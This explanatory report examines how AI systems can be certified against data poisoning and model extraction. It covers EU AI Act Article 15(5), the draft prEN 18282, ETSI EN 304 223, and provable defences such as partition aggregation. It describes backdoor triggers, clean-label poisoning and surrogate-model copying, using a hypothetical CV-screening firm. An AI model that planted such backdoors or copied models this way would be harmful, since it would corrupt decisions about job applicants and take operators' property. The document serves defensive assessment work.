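# Certifying that an AI system resists data poisoning and model extraction

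## What poisoning, extraction and certification mean

A machine-learning model is a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. A training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, until its outputs fit the examples. Building software this way exposes it to two attacks. In *data poisoning*, an attacker adds or alters training examples so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. In *model extraction*, an attacker queries a trained model and uses the answers to reproduce its behaviour or recover its parameters. Laws and standards now require some developers to show that their systems resist both attacks, but the risk assessors who judge these claims often cannot inspect all the training data.

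### How developers train a model, and where attackers get in

Large models are developed and used in stages, often by different organisations. In *pretraining*, a developer trains a model to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, much of it collected from the public web. In *fine-tuning*, a developer, often a different one, trains the model further on a much smaller set of examples chosen for a task or a manner of answering. In *deployment*, an operator puts the model into service, and users send it inputs and get answers. Many operators later *update* the model by training it again on newer data, some of which may come from users. A model that one organisation trained and another adapts is called a *base model*.

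Attackers can poison data at any stage of training, but pretraining gives them the most opportunity. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards agency NIST, cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens (word fragments) of text to make the best use of its computing power. Nobody reads all of that text, and usually no single organisation controls it. Some publishers distribute a dataset as a list of web addresses, so an attacker who buys a few of the listed domains can change what a developer downloads. Fine-tuning sets are smaller, but developers gather some of them from large numbers of contributors, any of whom may be hostile. Attackers have also poisoned models through updates. The real incidents that *Adversarial Machine Learning* lists, including Microsoft's chatbot Tay in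 2016 and Google's Gmail spam filter, all involved models that kept learning after release from data sent by outsiders.

Extraction has to wait for deployment, since the attacker needs a working model to question.

The word "poisoning" now covers more than training data. In *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, Natanzi and Tang (2026) divide the life of a language-model system into eight stages and warn that the word alone is too vague, because the thing poisoned may be a pretraining corpus, a tool description, a stored memory or even a monitoring log. The difference matters to an assessor because it affects whether deleting the poisoned item fixes the problem. A hostile document in a collection that the model consults while answering changes what the model reads, and the operator can delete it. Poisoned training data changes the model's parameters,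 and deleting the offending record after training does not reverse that change.

### A firm that screens job applicants

A hypothetical firm builds a system for screening job applicants. It licenses a base model from another company and fine-tunes it on 50,000 of its own records, each containing a CV, a job description and a recruiter's decision to shortlist or reject. The firm can read all of these records but cannot see the base model's pretraining data.

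The invented firm's position is ordinary. For *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank's compliance and software teams on a screening pipeline. A third-party model helps to parse CVs, score them against the job description and produce a shortlist, and a human recruiter makes the final decision. Their system uses the third-party model unmodified, while the invented firm also fine-tunes its model, which gives an attacker one more way in. Recruitment counts as a high-risk use under the European Union's AI Act, and the company that builds a system on someone else's model is responsible for the finished system's compliance. Punzi and colleagues worry that this company may lack the technical information it needs to show compliance, because the base model's maker holds it.

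Applicants could poison the 50,000 records even though the firm holds them, because applicants wrote the CVs. An applicant controls the text of a training example but not the recruiter's decision attached to it. Vassilev and colleagues call an attack of this kind clean-label poisoning and regard it as a realistic threat. It typically takes more poisoned examples than an attack in which the attacker also sets the labels, but one source can supply many of them. A staffing agency that has sent in 400 CVs over the years has written 0.8% of the firm's fine-tuning data.

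The firm also cannot count on fine-tuning with its own clean records to remove hidden behaviour that came with the base model. Vassilev and colleagues cite attacks in which behaviour planted in a pretrained model persisted after fine-tuning by downstream users, and others in which it persisted after additional safety training.

### What the poison is for

Attackers poison data for different purposes, and the purpose affects how likely anyone is to notice. *Untargeted* poisoning makes the model perform worse overall. In an early attack on spam filters, researchers trained the filter on messages labeled as spam that contained many words from legitimate mail, and it began to reject legitimate mail. An operator who monitors ordinary performance figures will usually notice the drop. At the screening firm, recruiters would start complaining about the shortlists.

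*Targeted* poisoning changes the model's output on one or a few chosen inputs and leaves its other outputs unchanged. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) gives the example of a loan applicant who poisons the training data so that the model approves their loan. The paper measures a decision's robustness as the smallest number of training labels that someone would have to change before a classifier of the given kind could decide the case the other way. If changing three labels out of 50,000 would be enough, the decision is fragile, whether or not an attacker exists.

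A *backdoor* is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input meets a condition chosen by the attacker, called the *trigger*. In the first published case, from 2017, the trigger was a small patch on an image. Researchers added the patch to some training pictures and changed their labels, and the classifier learned to give the false label to anything with the patch. At the screening firm, a trigger might be the name of an obscure professional certificate that moves any CV containing it to the top of the list. Vassilev and colleagues observe that a backdoor attacker needs control over data both in training, to plant the association, and in use, to set it off. Job applicants can easily meet this requirement, since the people who wrote last year's CVs can send in new ones.

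Backdoors are the most difficult attacks for an assessor to detect because the attacker wants performance on clean inputs to stay unchanged. A screening system could score 94% on a held-out test set and still contain a backdoor that works every time, as long as no CV in the test set mentions the certificate. Backdoors are usually measured by their *attack success rate*, the share of inputs containing the trigger that produce the attacker's intended behaviour. Researchers who planted the backdoor can measure this easily, but an assessor who does not know the trigger has no such inputs to test.

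### Copying behaviour and recovering parameters

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, give extraction a compact definition. The attacker can send inputs to a target model M and see its outputs, up to a *query budget* of B questions. The attacker chooses N inputs x₁ … x_N, with N no larger than B, records each answer M(xᵢ), and trains a *surrogate* M′ to make the total disagreement

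Σ L(M′(xᵢ), M(xᵢ))

as small as possible, where L measures how far apart two answers are. The surrogate may start from a smaller pretrained model or from nothing. Training one model on another's outputs is called *distillation*. Companies do it routinely with their own models, and it becomes a form of extraction when someone does it without permission.

An extractor may instead try to recover the parameters themselves. Vassilev and colleagues report that researchers queried commercial language models and derived the width of their internal representations and one layer of their weights, up to certain symmetries. Zhao and colleagues judge complete recovery impractical for models with billions of parameters. The realistic risk for the screening firm is therefore that a rival copies what its system does, since the rival doesn't need the exact weights if its surrogate picks the same applicants.

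Zhao and colleagues also classify two other attacks as extraction: recovering memorised training text and stealing the instructions an operator gives a model. Both can do serious harm, but neither produces a copy of the model, so evidence about either is only weak evidence about copying.

Model extraction can help an attacker poison a model. An attacker who cannot see inside the target can design poisoned examples against a surrogate and then use them on the original. Vassilev and colleagues describe this transfer as the most popular method for untargeted poisoning when the attacker has only partial knowledge. An operator who makes a model harder to copy may therefore also make some poisoning harder.

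### Two meanings of "certify"

To a mathematician working on these attacks, certifying a model means proving something about it. Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, set the problem out as follows. Let D be the training data and M(D) the model that a given training procedure produces from it (M is now the procedure, where above it was the target). Let T(D) be the set of all altered datasets that an attacker could make by changing at most n examples, and let J measure the damage. The worst the attacker can do is then

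max J(M(D̃)), taken over every D̃ in T(D).

A *mathematical certificate*, in its simplest form, is a proof that no attack within the stated budget can change an output. For example, it could prove that this applicant still reaches the shortlist if an attacker replaces any 20 of the 50,000 records with anything else. Its advantage is that it covers even attacks nobody has thought of yet, provided they stay inside T(D).

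The guarantee from Sosnin and colleagues holds only for one fixed random starting point and one fixed order of the training examples. They assume an attacker who has full knowledge of the training process, which is generous to the attacker, but who can interfere only through the data. Their method is both sound (it never gives a false assurance) and complete (it never misses a true one). They demonstrate this exactness on small linear models, which are very different from a language model that reads CVs.

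To a regulator, certification usually means a *conformity assessment*, the procedure that shows a system meets legal requirements or a standard. The AI Act, as reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines it as the process of demonstrating whether a high-risk system fulfils the requirements in one section of the Act. Punzi and colleagues list what that section covers, and most of it concerns how an organisation works: risk management, data governance, documentation, record-keeping and human oversight. Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity share one article out of seven. An assessor can complete the procedure without a mathematical proof, and can pass a system that carries *residual risk*, the risk that remains after protective measures. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a standard from one of Europe's official standards bodies,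 states that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems even after developers have applied the controls.

Confusing the two senses is harmful because readers can take "certified against data poisoning" to mean a theorem when the claim rests on a procedure. Vassilev and colleagues note that widely used machine-learning algorithms lack the security proofs cryptographers expect, and that most defences are used because they appear to work. A conformity assessment of a large system will therefore nearly always have to rely on something weaker than proof. Readers can also make the opposite mistake and treat a theorem as assurance about the whole system. If the screening firm obtained a certificate covering any 20 of its own records, the certificate would be valid, but it would not show whether the base model already had a backdoor when the firm received it.

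### What a claim of resistance has to contain

An assessor can check the claim "our system resists data poisoning" only once it specifies a property, an attacker's budget and the evidence that the property holds against that budget.

The property specifies what the attacker must be unable to bring about. For example, the firm might claim that no phrase in a CV can move an unqualified applicant onto the shortlist. The budget limits what the attacker can do. It should also state what the attacker knows, since someone who has the model's parameters can design better poison than someone who sees only the outcome of an application. Together, the property and budget form a *threat model*, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do.

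For poisoning, the main quantity is the *poison budget*, the number or share of training examples that the attacker controls. Giving both the number and the share is useful, because a budget that looks cautious as a percentage can be absurdly large or far too small as a count. A tenth of a percent of the firm's records is 50 CVs, while a tenth of a percent of a pretraining corpus could be billions of words. Experimenters have planted working backdoors with about 250 documents in models of quite different sizes.

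The evidence may be a proof, an experiment, a record of where the data came from, or observation of the system in use. Each kind supports only some claims. A proof about the fine-tuning records cannot support a claim about the pretraining data, and a log of normal behaviour from last year only weakly supports a claim about triggers that no one has used yet.

An extraction claim has the same parts. The firm might say that nobody who submits fewer than 20,000 CVs can train a surrogate that agrees with its system on more than 85% of new applicants, and offer as evidence the results of a team it hired to try. The 85% means little until someone has also measured how often an independently built system agrees with the firm's, because two competent screening systems will agree on many applicants without any copying.

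### Why the two threats need different claims

An attacker may have planted poisoned examples years before an assessment, in data that the base model's maker collected and the screening firm will never see. ETSI expects developers to discover poison in public data after training, if at all. Its standard therefore has them document how they obtained such data, including at least the source and date of collection, so that when someone reports an attack they can check whether they collected the poisoned data. These records help only after an attack is reported, and the firm benefits from them for its base model only if the maker kept them and shares them. The firm, however, would like to claim that a model it did not train contains nothing hidden.

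Extraction is mostly a future risk, and it happens through access that the operator controls. The firm decides who gets an account, how many CVs an account may submit in a day, and whether the system returns a detailed score or only a yes or no. It can also keep logs. ETSI gives limits on the rate of access as an example of a control against reverse engineering. None of this brings the risk to zero, because any answer that is useful to a customer is also a training example for a surrogate, and Vassilev and colleagues caution that motivated and well-resourced attackers can get around query limits and detection. The distillation campaigns that AI companies reported in 2026 suggest that such attackers exist. The firm can sensibly claim only that copying its system would take a certain number of queries and amount of money, and carry a certain risk of detection.

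The effort needed to copy the system depends on who is copying it. A client company's recruiters may submit thousands of CVs and see a score for each, while an applicant learns at most whether they got an interview. A rival that licenses the same base model already has most of the system and has to copy only what the firm's 50,000 records added.

Once the firm updates its model, poisoning can happen after release, as extraction does. If the firm retrains every quarter on new applications, new poisoned data can enter after the assessor has left, and a finding about January's model does not carry over to April's. ETSI advises developers to treat a major update as a new version of the model and repeat security testing.

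## What laws and standards ask assessors to show

The clearest legal requirement to resist data poisoning is Article 15(5) of the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. Article 15 requires the *provider* of a high-risk system (whoever develops it, or has it developed, and markets it under their own name) to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. Paragraph 5 covers attacks but sets no numerical thresholds, and the European standard that should explain how to comply with it is still a draft.

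### Article 15(5) of the AI Act

Paragraph 5, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires high-risk systems to be resilient against unauthorised third parties who try to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. The technical solutions must suit the circumstances and the risks. To address weaknesses specific to AI, they must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for data poisoning, model poisoning, inputs designed to make the model err, confidentiality attacks and model flaws.

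Model poisoning here means tampering with pre-trained components. If someone plants a backdoor in web pages that the maker of the screening firm's base model later collects, the attack is data poisoning for the maker and model poisoning for the firm, which receives a tampered component. Since the paragraph covers both, the firm can't leave the base model out of its assessment on the ground that it never held the data.

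Extraction is harder to find in the text. Copying the screening system does not change its use, outputs or performance, so the opening duty does not obviously cover it. Article 15 addresses extraction through the term "confidentiality attacks", which it does not define. It is also unclear whether "unauthorised third parties" includes a client with a paid account who submits 20,000 CVs and trains a surrogate on the scores, because that client has permission to use the system but not to copy it.

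The opening duty is more plausibly a duty to take suitable measures when read with the "appropriate level" in paragraph 1, although on its own it could be read as a promise that attacks will fail. The words "where appropriate" leave the provider considerable room in choosing those measures. Doing less is sometimes sensible, since a system that returns only yes or no to six recruiters in one office probably needs little protection against copying. But the firm could also argue that searching its base model for backdoors is inappropriate because no search is reliable, and Article 15 contains no test for whether such an argument is sound or merely convenient.

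Article 15 of the EU AI Act does not set a poison budget, an attack success rate or a query budget. Providers must declare their accuracy figures in the instructions for use. Article 13 also requires them to state the level of cybersecurity against which they tested the system, but neither article defines a unit for that level. Article 15 requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks for accuracy, robustness and "any other relevant performance metrics", but does not name cybersecurity.

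What is appropriate depends on the risks, so an assessor has to start with the provider's risk management. Recital 66 of the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya presents alongside Article 15, lists risk management, the quality and relevance of datasets, record-keeping and cybersecurity as requirements for the same systems. At the screening firm, risk management should identify who might want to poison the data, and data governance should show who wrote the 50,000 CVs. Passing a data quality check is weak evidence that the data has not been poisoned, because a clean-label poisoned CV can be relevant, complete and correctly labelled.

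Paragraph 4 also requires providers of systems that keep learning after release to reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later training. The firm would have to address this risk if it retrained its model on shortlists the model had helped produce. This feedback can occur without an attacker, and preventing it would not stop a staffing agency from submitting poisoned CVs.

### Who assesses, and from when

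For a recruitment system, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, states in a recital that, of the uses the Act lists as high-risk in their own right, outside assessment bodies currently have a role only in biometrics. For AI built into regulated products, the procedure depends on the law for that product. If that law lets a manufacturer rely on harmonised standards instead of an outside body, the manufacturer can still choose to do so.

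The person who judges whether the screening firm's system resists poisoning will therefore probably be the firm's employee or paid consultant. Either would have a stake in the result. An employee can read all the records and training code without negotiating for access, but knows no more than an outsider about the base model's pretraining data.

No provider has to comply with Article 15 yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus postponed them because standards and national authorities were late. They will now apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 and to systems in regulated products from 2 August 2028. The law firm Cuatrecasas notes in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* that the stand-alone group includes employment, so the 2027 date applies to the screening firm.

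Some systems will be exempt for longer. If a provider lawfully puts the first unit of a type and model on the market before the relevant date, it can keep supplying that type without new obligations as long as the design stays unchanged. A significant design change triggers the full requirements, including the conformity assessment. The European Union's recital on this point does not settle whether retraining counts as a design change. This matters for poisoning because a firm that retrains every quarter on new CVs can take in newly poisoned data each time without changing its design.

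Under the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers products with digital elements, a high-risk AI system that meets the essential cybersecurity requirements also counts as meeting those of Article 15, to the extent that the product's EU declaration of conformity covers them. An assessor who receives such a declaration should check whether it covers training data, because evidence of encrypted storage and secure updates doesn't show whether the model can resist a CV that an applicant wrote to mislead it.

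### The draft standard, prEN 18282

A provider can comply with the Act without following any standard, but following a *harmonised standard* makes compliance much easier to argue. European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the European Commission's request to support a law. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews the published standard against the Act and, if it approves, cites the standard in the Official Journal. Providers who follow the standard then have a *presumption of conformity*, which means authorities presume they meet the requirements the standard covers.

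The intended standard for Article 15(5) is prEN 18282, a draft that a joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC published for comment in May 2026. The draft, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), is meant to provide "objective criteria" for deciding whether a given solution achieves its security goal. Readers have to buy the full requirements, which DIN's German catalogue lists from €149.80, but the contents list is public and shows the order of work.

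The screening firm would first establish what the system is for, where it runs and which assets need protection. It would then identify vulnerabilities (applicants write the training text) and threats (an applicant or agency might exploit this), and determine which of the resulting risks are relevant and which it can accept. It would choose measures only after that. For each of data poisoning, model poisoning and confidentiality attacks, the draft groups the measures under the five verbs of Article 15(5), from "prevent" to "control". The draft then covers testing, with separate clauses on poisoning resistance, confidentiality and acceptance criteria, and finally documentation.

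Not all of the five verbs require a measure to succeed. CEN and CENELEC define detection as a measure "intended to identify" an attack or an attempted one, and control as a measure intended to limit or manage the consequences over time. A filter for suspicious CVs could therefore meet the definition of detection and still miss every poisoned CV. The testing clauses cover how well the filter works.

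The clauses on poisoning resistance testing and acceptance criteria each take up less than a page, although the standard has to cover every kind of high-risk system, from exam marking to medical devices. They are therefore unlikely to set a poison budget and a maximum attack success rate for each kind, and the provider will probably have to set and defend those figures. The contents list has a heading for assumptions about the attacker's knowledge, but it is under adversarial testing, which has a separate clause from poisoning. An assessor should ask for the same assumptions in a poisoning test, including whether the testers knew the trigger.

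Article 15 leaves open whether model extraction counts as a confidentiality attack, but a note in the draft names it as an example. The draft's definition of such an attack covers extracting, inferring or reconstructing sensitive information about training data, model parameters or "proprietary system behaviour". A separate definition, in the longer sample that accompanies iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* listing, describes extraction as copying the model or its parameters, "or sufficient parts thereof", through direct access or by submitting inputs and observing outputs.

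This definition is wider than the one security researchers usually use for extraction, because it covers both a thief who downloads the parameters from a server and a client who trains a surrogate on the model's answers. The two attacks need largely different defences, since securing the server does not stop the client. The definition also leaves the assessor to decide how much copying is "sufficient". A surrogate that picks the same applicants with entirely different parameters has arguably not copied the model, but it seems to fall within the broader definition of a confidentiality attack because it reproduces proprietary behaviour.

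Similarly, passing confidentiality testing is evidence that a system resists copying only if testers tried to copy it. The same note lists *membership inference*, which means working out whether a particular person's record was in the training data, and *model inversion*, the standards' term for inferring sensitive facts about that data. A firm could test thoroughly for both and learn almost nothing about how many queries a rival would need to build a surrogate.

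Under data poisoning, the CEN and CENELEC draft also includes data that a system consults while answering, whereas Article 15(5) of the Act mentions only the training data set. A single test result for "data poisoning" may therefore mix faults that are easy to repair with faults that are not.

CEN and CENELEC accept in their introduction that nobody can eliminate every cybersecurity risk, and they state that the document "does not provide guarantees against all possible attacks". It aims for proportionate, evidence-based mitigation in line with the state of the art. A provider may replace a technique that is "not reasonably attainable" with alternative measures if the provider can justify them in the technical documentation.

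This allowance is hard to avoid because a firm that licenses a base model cannot filter pretraining data it has never seen, and a standard that required filtering would exclude most of the market. The firm might instead test the model's behaviour, limit what the model can decide alone and have a recruiter review the shortlist. These measures may reduce the harm from a backdoor, but they don't show that the pretraining data was clean. An assessor should record the substitution as a gap in the evidence even if the standard accepts it as compliance.

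### Where the draft stands

National bodies collected comments on prEN 18282 over the early summer of 2026. The comment period closed on 14 July in Lithuania, according to the Lithuanian Standards Board's *prEN 18282* entry, and on 15 July in Germany. Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's official standards portal, still lists prEN 18282 as under development. Its list is recent enough to include the finished quality management standard, EN 18286, which took effect on 14 October 2026 according to Digital Policy Alert, a regulation tracker. The iTeh Standards sales listing gives 12 January 2027 as the forecast publication date for prEN 18282. If that date holds, less than eleven months will remain for the Commission to review the standard and for providers of stand-alone systems to apply it.

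In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) described an exceptional, temporary measure that could save time on AI standards. If the enquiry has a positive outcome, they can skip the formal vote, and the committee deals with the comments in the next version. If prEN 18282 took this route, an expert's objection that the poisoning test is too weak would wait for the second edition while providers worked from the first. The Commission's review would then be the main remaining chance to catch the weakness before the presumption of conformity took effect.

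Until the harmonised standards are available, providers can use a guide to conformity assessment from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, which describes it as non-binding.

### ETSI's baseline requirements

ETSI's EN 304 223, by contrast, is finished. ETSI adopted it on 8 December 2025 and gave national bodies until 30 September 2026 to make it a national standard. Its provisions are short. For an assessor, the important distinction is between "shall" provisions, which are requirements, and "should" provisions, which are recommendations that a developer can ignore without making the system non-conforming. The provisions closest to poisoning and extraction divide as follows.

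| Subject | Required by ETSI ("shall") | Recommended by ETSI ("should") |
|---|---|---|
| Public training data | Document how the developer obtained it, where it came from and how the model uses it | Record at least the source, such as a page's address, and the date and time of collection |
| Access through an API (a programming interface) | Apply controls that mitigate attacks, for example rate limits | |
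| Testing before release | Test every model and system as part of a security assessment | Use independent testers; check whether outputs let users reverse engineer non-public aspects of the model or its training data |
| Poorly documented components | Justify the choice in writing, assess the risk and add mitigating controls | |
| Operation | Log system and user actions | Analyse the logs for anomalies, including signs of poisoning |

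For public data, recording each page's address and time of collection is only recommended. These details would let a developer match a reported attack to particular pages. A developer who leaves them out can still conform, but may be unable to trace poison that someone else has found. How well such records help detect poison in the first place is a separate problem.

ETSI also requires organisations to check and sanitise data, but only as far as their access allows. The screening firm would have to check its own 50,000 records, and check again when it revised the model in response to user feedback or continuous learning. In practice it would not have to check the pretraining data, because it has no access to it. This is fair to the firm, but it means a system can conform even if the base model's maker never examined the pretraining data, which is the largest body of training data.

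Three other requirements address the base model from outside. The firm must carry out due diligence on its supplier and re-run evaluations on any released model it means to use. A developer who makes model components available to others must publish cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints computed from the files, so that recipients can check the files against them. A matching hash shows that nobody altered the file on its way to the firm, but it cannot reveal a backdoor that was already there when the developer computed the hash. Re-run evaluations will also miss the backdoor unless they happen to include its trigger.

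ETSI does not forbid operators from buying a component whose maker documents almost nothing, but they must explain the purchase. The standard's example of an explanation is that no other supplier offered the component. An assessor can learn from this why the firm took the risk, but not how large the risk is. Operators must at least share the explanation with end-users, so a client company can question it.

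Extraction gets less attention. ETSI defines data poisoning and model inversion but not model extraction, and it doesn't include extraction in its examples for threat modelling. It gives the rate limit in the table as an example of a control against both reverse engineering and rapid poisoning, but no provision sets a figure for it. Under a cap of 500 CVs a day, one client could still submit 20,000 in 40 days, and four cooperating accounts could do so in ten. The provision closest to an extraction test, the check on what outputs reveal, is a recommendation, so a developer could conform to EN 304 223 without ever having tried to copy its own model.

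### The missing assessment method, and NIST's guidance

EN 304 223 refers assessors to a companion specification, TS 104 216, for guidance on evaluating systems against its provisions. In January 2026 WiredGov, a British service that carries government announcements, described this conformity assessment as still in development. For the requirement to mitigate attacks through an API, an assessor might accept a written policy, a configuration file showing the rate limit, or a report from a team that tried to build a surrogate model within that limit. Of these, only the team's test measures resistance to copying. Without a settled method, two competent assessors could reach different verdicts on the same system.

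In January, ETSI (2026) launched another specification, TS 104 008, and proposed automated, continuing assessment in place of audits at a single point in time. It said such audits were "no longer sufficient" for systems that change through updates and retraining. Continuing assessment would suit a firm that retrains every quarter. But automation can repeat only the checks that someone has specified, so a monthly test that does not include a backdoor's trigger will miss that backdoor every month.

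NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025 edition; ETSI's reference list still cites the 2023 edition) is a taxonomy, so a system cannot pass or fail it, and using it creates no presumption of conformity. It is more useful than either European document for writing a threat model, because it distinguishes attacks by what the attacker wants, knows and controls. A sensible assessor would use it to choose which attacks to test, then check the system against the duties in the European texts.

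### What a certificate of conformity would assert

Because the screening firm assesses itself, it would sign an EU declaration of conformity rather than receive a certificate, which outside bodies issue. Both mainly assert that the system meets the Act's requirements. By signing, the firm would in effect claim that it considered poisoning and extraction, took the measures it judged appropriate and can document its reasons. If it followed a standard that the Commission had cited, authorities would presume that it had complied with the Act, but that presumption would not make an attack less likely to succeed.

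By signing the declaration, the firm would not be claiming that the base model is free of backdoors. Nor would it be claiming that its decisions withstand 20 poisoned records, or that copying the system takes at least 20,000 queries, unless it chose to make those claims and tested them. Article 15 itself would not prevent two providers from signing the same declaration after very different tests. One might plant 20 poisoned CVs, look for a trigger it already knows and find it. The other might hire an outside team, allow it 500 CVs and not tell its own staff what the trigger is.

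The two firms could differ in their instructions for use, where Article 13 requires providers to state the level of cybersecurity they tested. The first firm might write that its system offers "a high level of protection against data poisoning". The second could report how many CVs its testers controlled, how often the trigger worked, and that nobody tested the base model's pretraining data.

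## Proofs that a limited amount of poison cannot change an output

Mathematical certificates are hard to obtain for neural networks because a single training example can influence every parameter, and therefore every output. The simplest solution is to split the training data among many models so that each example affects only one of them.

### Splitting the data and taking a vote

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) replaces one model with a vote among many. Suppose the screening firm applies this method to its 50,000 records. It assigns each record to one of 1,000 parts using a hash function, a fixed rule that turns the contents of a record into a number. The assignment depends only on the record's contents, so adding a record doesn't move any other record to a different part. The firm then trains a separate model on each part, which contains about 50 records. When a new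 application arrives, all 1,000 models vote on it, and the system outputs the decision with the most votes.

Suppose 620 models vote to shortlist an applicant, 300 vote to reject, and 80 vote to refer the case to a senior recruiter. If an attacker adds one record to the training data, it lands in one part and affects one model. At worst, that model switches from "shortlist" to "reject", which cuts the lead by two, from 320 to 318. Removing a record has the same effect. Erasing a lead of g votes therefore takes about g/2 changes, and this decision survives 320/2 = 160 of them. To survive 250 changes, it would need a lead of about 500, for example 720 votes to 220.

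After exactly 160 changes the vote could stand at 460 to 460. Levine and Feizi break ties in favour of whichever outcome comes first in a fixed numbering, and their bound has a term for this. If outcome c wins with n(c) votes, the certified number of changes is

ρ = ⌊ ( n(c) − max [ n(c′) + 1(c′ < c) ] ) / 2 ⌋, with the maximum taken over every rival outcome c′.

The term 1(c′ < c) equals 1 if the rival comes earlier in the numbering and 0 otherwise, and the outer brackets mean rounding down. If "shortlist" comes before "reject", the applicant's certificate is 160. If "reject" comes first, it is (620 − 301)/2 = 159.5, which rounds down to 159. A guarantee against 250 changes requires a lead of 500 in the first case and 501 in the second.

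The proof holds even if a single bad record can completely control a model's vote and the attacker knows the hash function. It requires each model to depend only on its own part of the training data, so Levine and Feizi sort the examples before training and fix the random seed.

An altered record counts as two changes, because altering it removes the old version from one part of the training data and may add the new version to another. A certificate of 160 changes therefore covers 160 added CVs but only 80 altered ones.

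The firm computes the certificate from the data it has, and the certificate holds even if that data already contains poison. If outsiders planted 150 of the 50,000 records, deleting them would be 150 changes, so models trained on the remaining records would also have shortlisted the applicant.

The staffing agency that sent in 400 CVs is a harder case. Deleting them all would count as 400 changes, which an output can withstand only if it leads by about 800 votes. Even a unanimous vote among 1,000 models can certify at most 500 changes. The firm could do better by hashing on the agency's name instead of the CV's contents. All 400 CVs would then go to one part and could alter at most one vote. The certificate would count agencies instead of records, and it would hold only if an agency could not submit CVs under other names.

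### What the vote costs

A model trained on 0.1% of the data usually performs poorly. Levine and Feizi measured this effect on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs in ten classes. In the table below, the certificate is the number of added or removed examples at which half the test images are still correctly classified and certified. The total time is the reported training time per part multiplied by the number of parts, on a single graphics processor.

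| Dataset | Parts | Examples per part | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Median certificate | Total training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 | 6.6 hours |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 | 13.5 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 | 1.2 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 | 2.4 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none | 5 hours |

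The method works well on the digits, which are easy to learn from a few examples. On the photographs, splitting the data into more parts made the certificate smaller, even though it allows a larger lead in principle. With 1,000 parts, the vote was wrong on more than half the images, so no median certificate exists. Screening CVs is surely more like classifying the photographs than the digits, because no one could learn to judge applicants from 50 past decisions without already knowing how to read.

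Training the 1,000 models is less of a burden than using them, because each model trains on little data and the firm can train them in parallel. After training, the firm must keep all 1,000 models and run every one of them on every application.

Levine and Feizi also offer a certificate against an attacker who can change only labels. Each model can then learn from all the inputs without their labels, and uses only the labels from its own part of the data. On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 parts, the vote reached 89.0% accuracy and a median certificate of 392 flipped labels. This would protect the screening firm against a dishonest recruiter who records false decisions, but not against applicants, who write the CVs and don't change the labels.

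A better algorithm may not improve much on these figures. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a learner needs at least n clean examples to get a prediction right, a dataset of N examples can tolerate at most on the order of N/n poisoned ones. If this is true, partition aggregation with the most data-efficient learner is within a constant factor of the best possible defence. For a task that takes 500 CVs to learn, the firm's 50,000 records could tolerate on the order of 50,000/500 = 100 poisoned ones. The conjecture is unproven, but it would explain why the certificates for hard tasks are so small.

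### Adding noise to the labels

*Randomized smoothing* gets its votes by adding noise instead of splitting the data. Researchers first used it against altered inputs. They add random noise to many copies of an image, classify each copy and output the most common answer. The larger the majority, the more an attacker can alter the image without changing that answer. Rosenfeld (2020), in *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise-certified defenses to data poisoning attacks*, describes how to apply the idea to training labels by repeatedly flipping labels at random and training a classifier on the result. Again, a larger majority means that an attacker can flip more labels without changing the most common answer. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020), the paper on which the article is based, presents this as one case of a general method.

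A useful bound would require thousands of retrainings, which is impractical for large models. The method therefore uses a linear classifier on top of features that an existing model extracts. For a given test input, the labels y affect the prediction only through a weighted sum α·y, and the weights α do not depend on the labels. The classifier outputs 1 if the sum is at least ½ and 0 otherwise, so retraining on new labels only requires recomputing this sum. A standard inequality for sums of independent random variables also removes the need to sample, so the guarantee holds with certainty rather than with high probability.

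On images of the digits 1 and 7, an undefended network did worse than guessing once 4% of the training labels were wrong, while the smoothed classifier kept a certified accuracy of 75%. The method did less well on all ten digits, where Levine and Feizi put its accuracy below 60% even without an attack. It also assumes that the feature extractor has not been poisoned. If the features come from a poisoned model, the certificate is still mathematically valid, but it covers only the labels used afterwards.

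Rosenfeld says the guarantee is that the output won't change, not that it is correct; if the classifier is wrong, "it would have been wrong anyways." The same is true of partition aggregation. If 900 of the firm's 1,000 models reject a qualified applicant, the rejection is certified against a large amount of poison even though it is wrong.

### Differential privacy and its group bound

*Differential privacy* is a guarantee that no single record has much effect on the result of a randomised procedure. Its main purpose is to protect the people whose records are in a dataset, but a limit on each record's influence is also a limit on poison. Let M be a training procedure that adds random noise, and let D and D′ be datasets that differ in one record. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set E of possible results,

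Pr[M(D) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ E] + δ.

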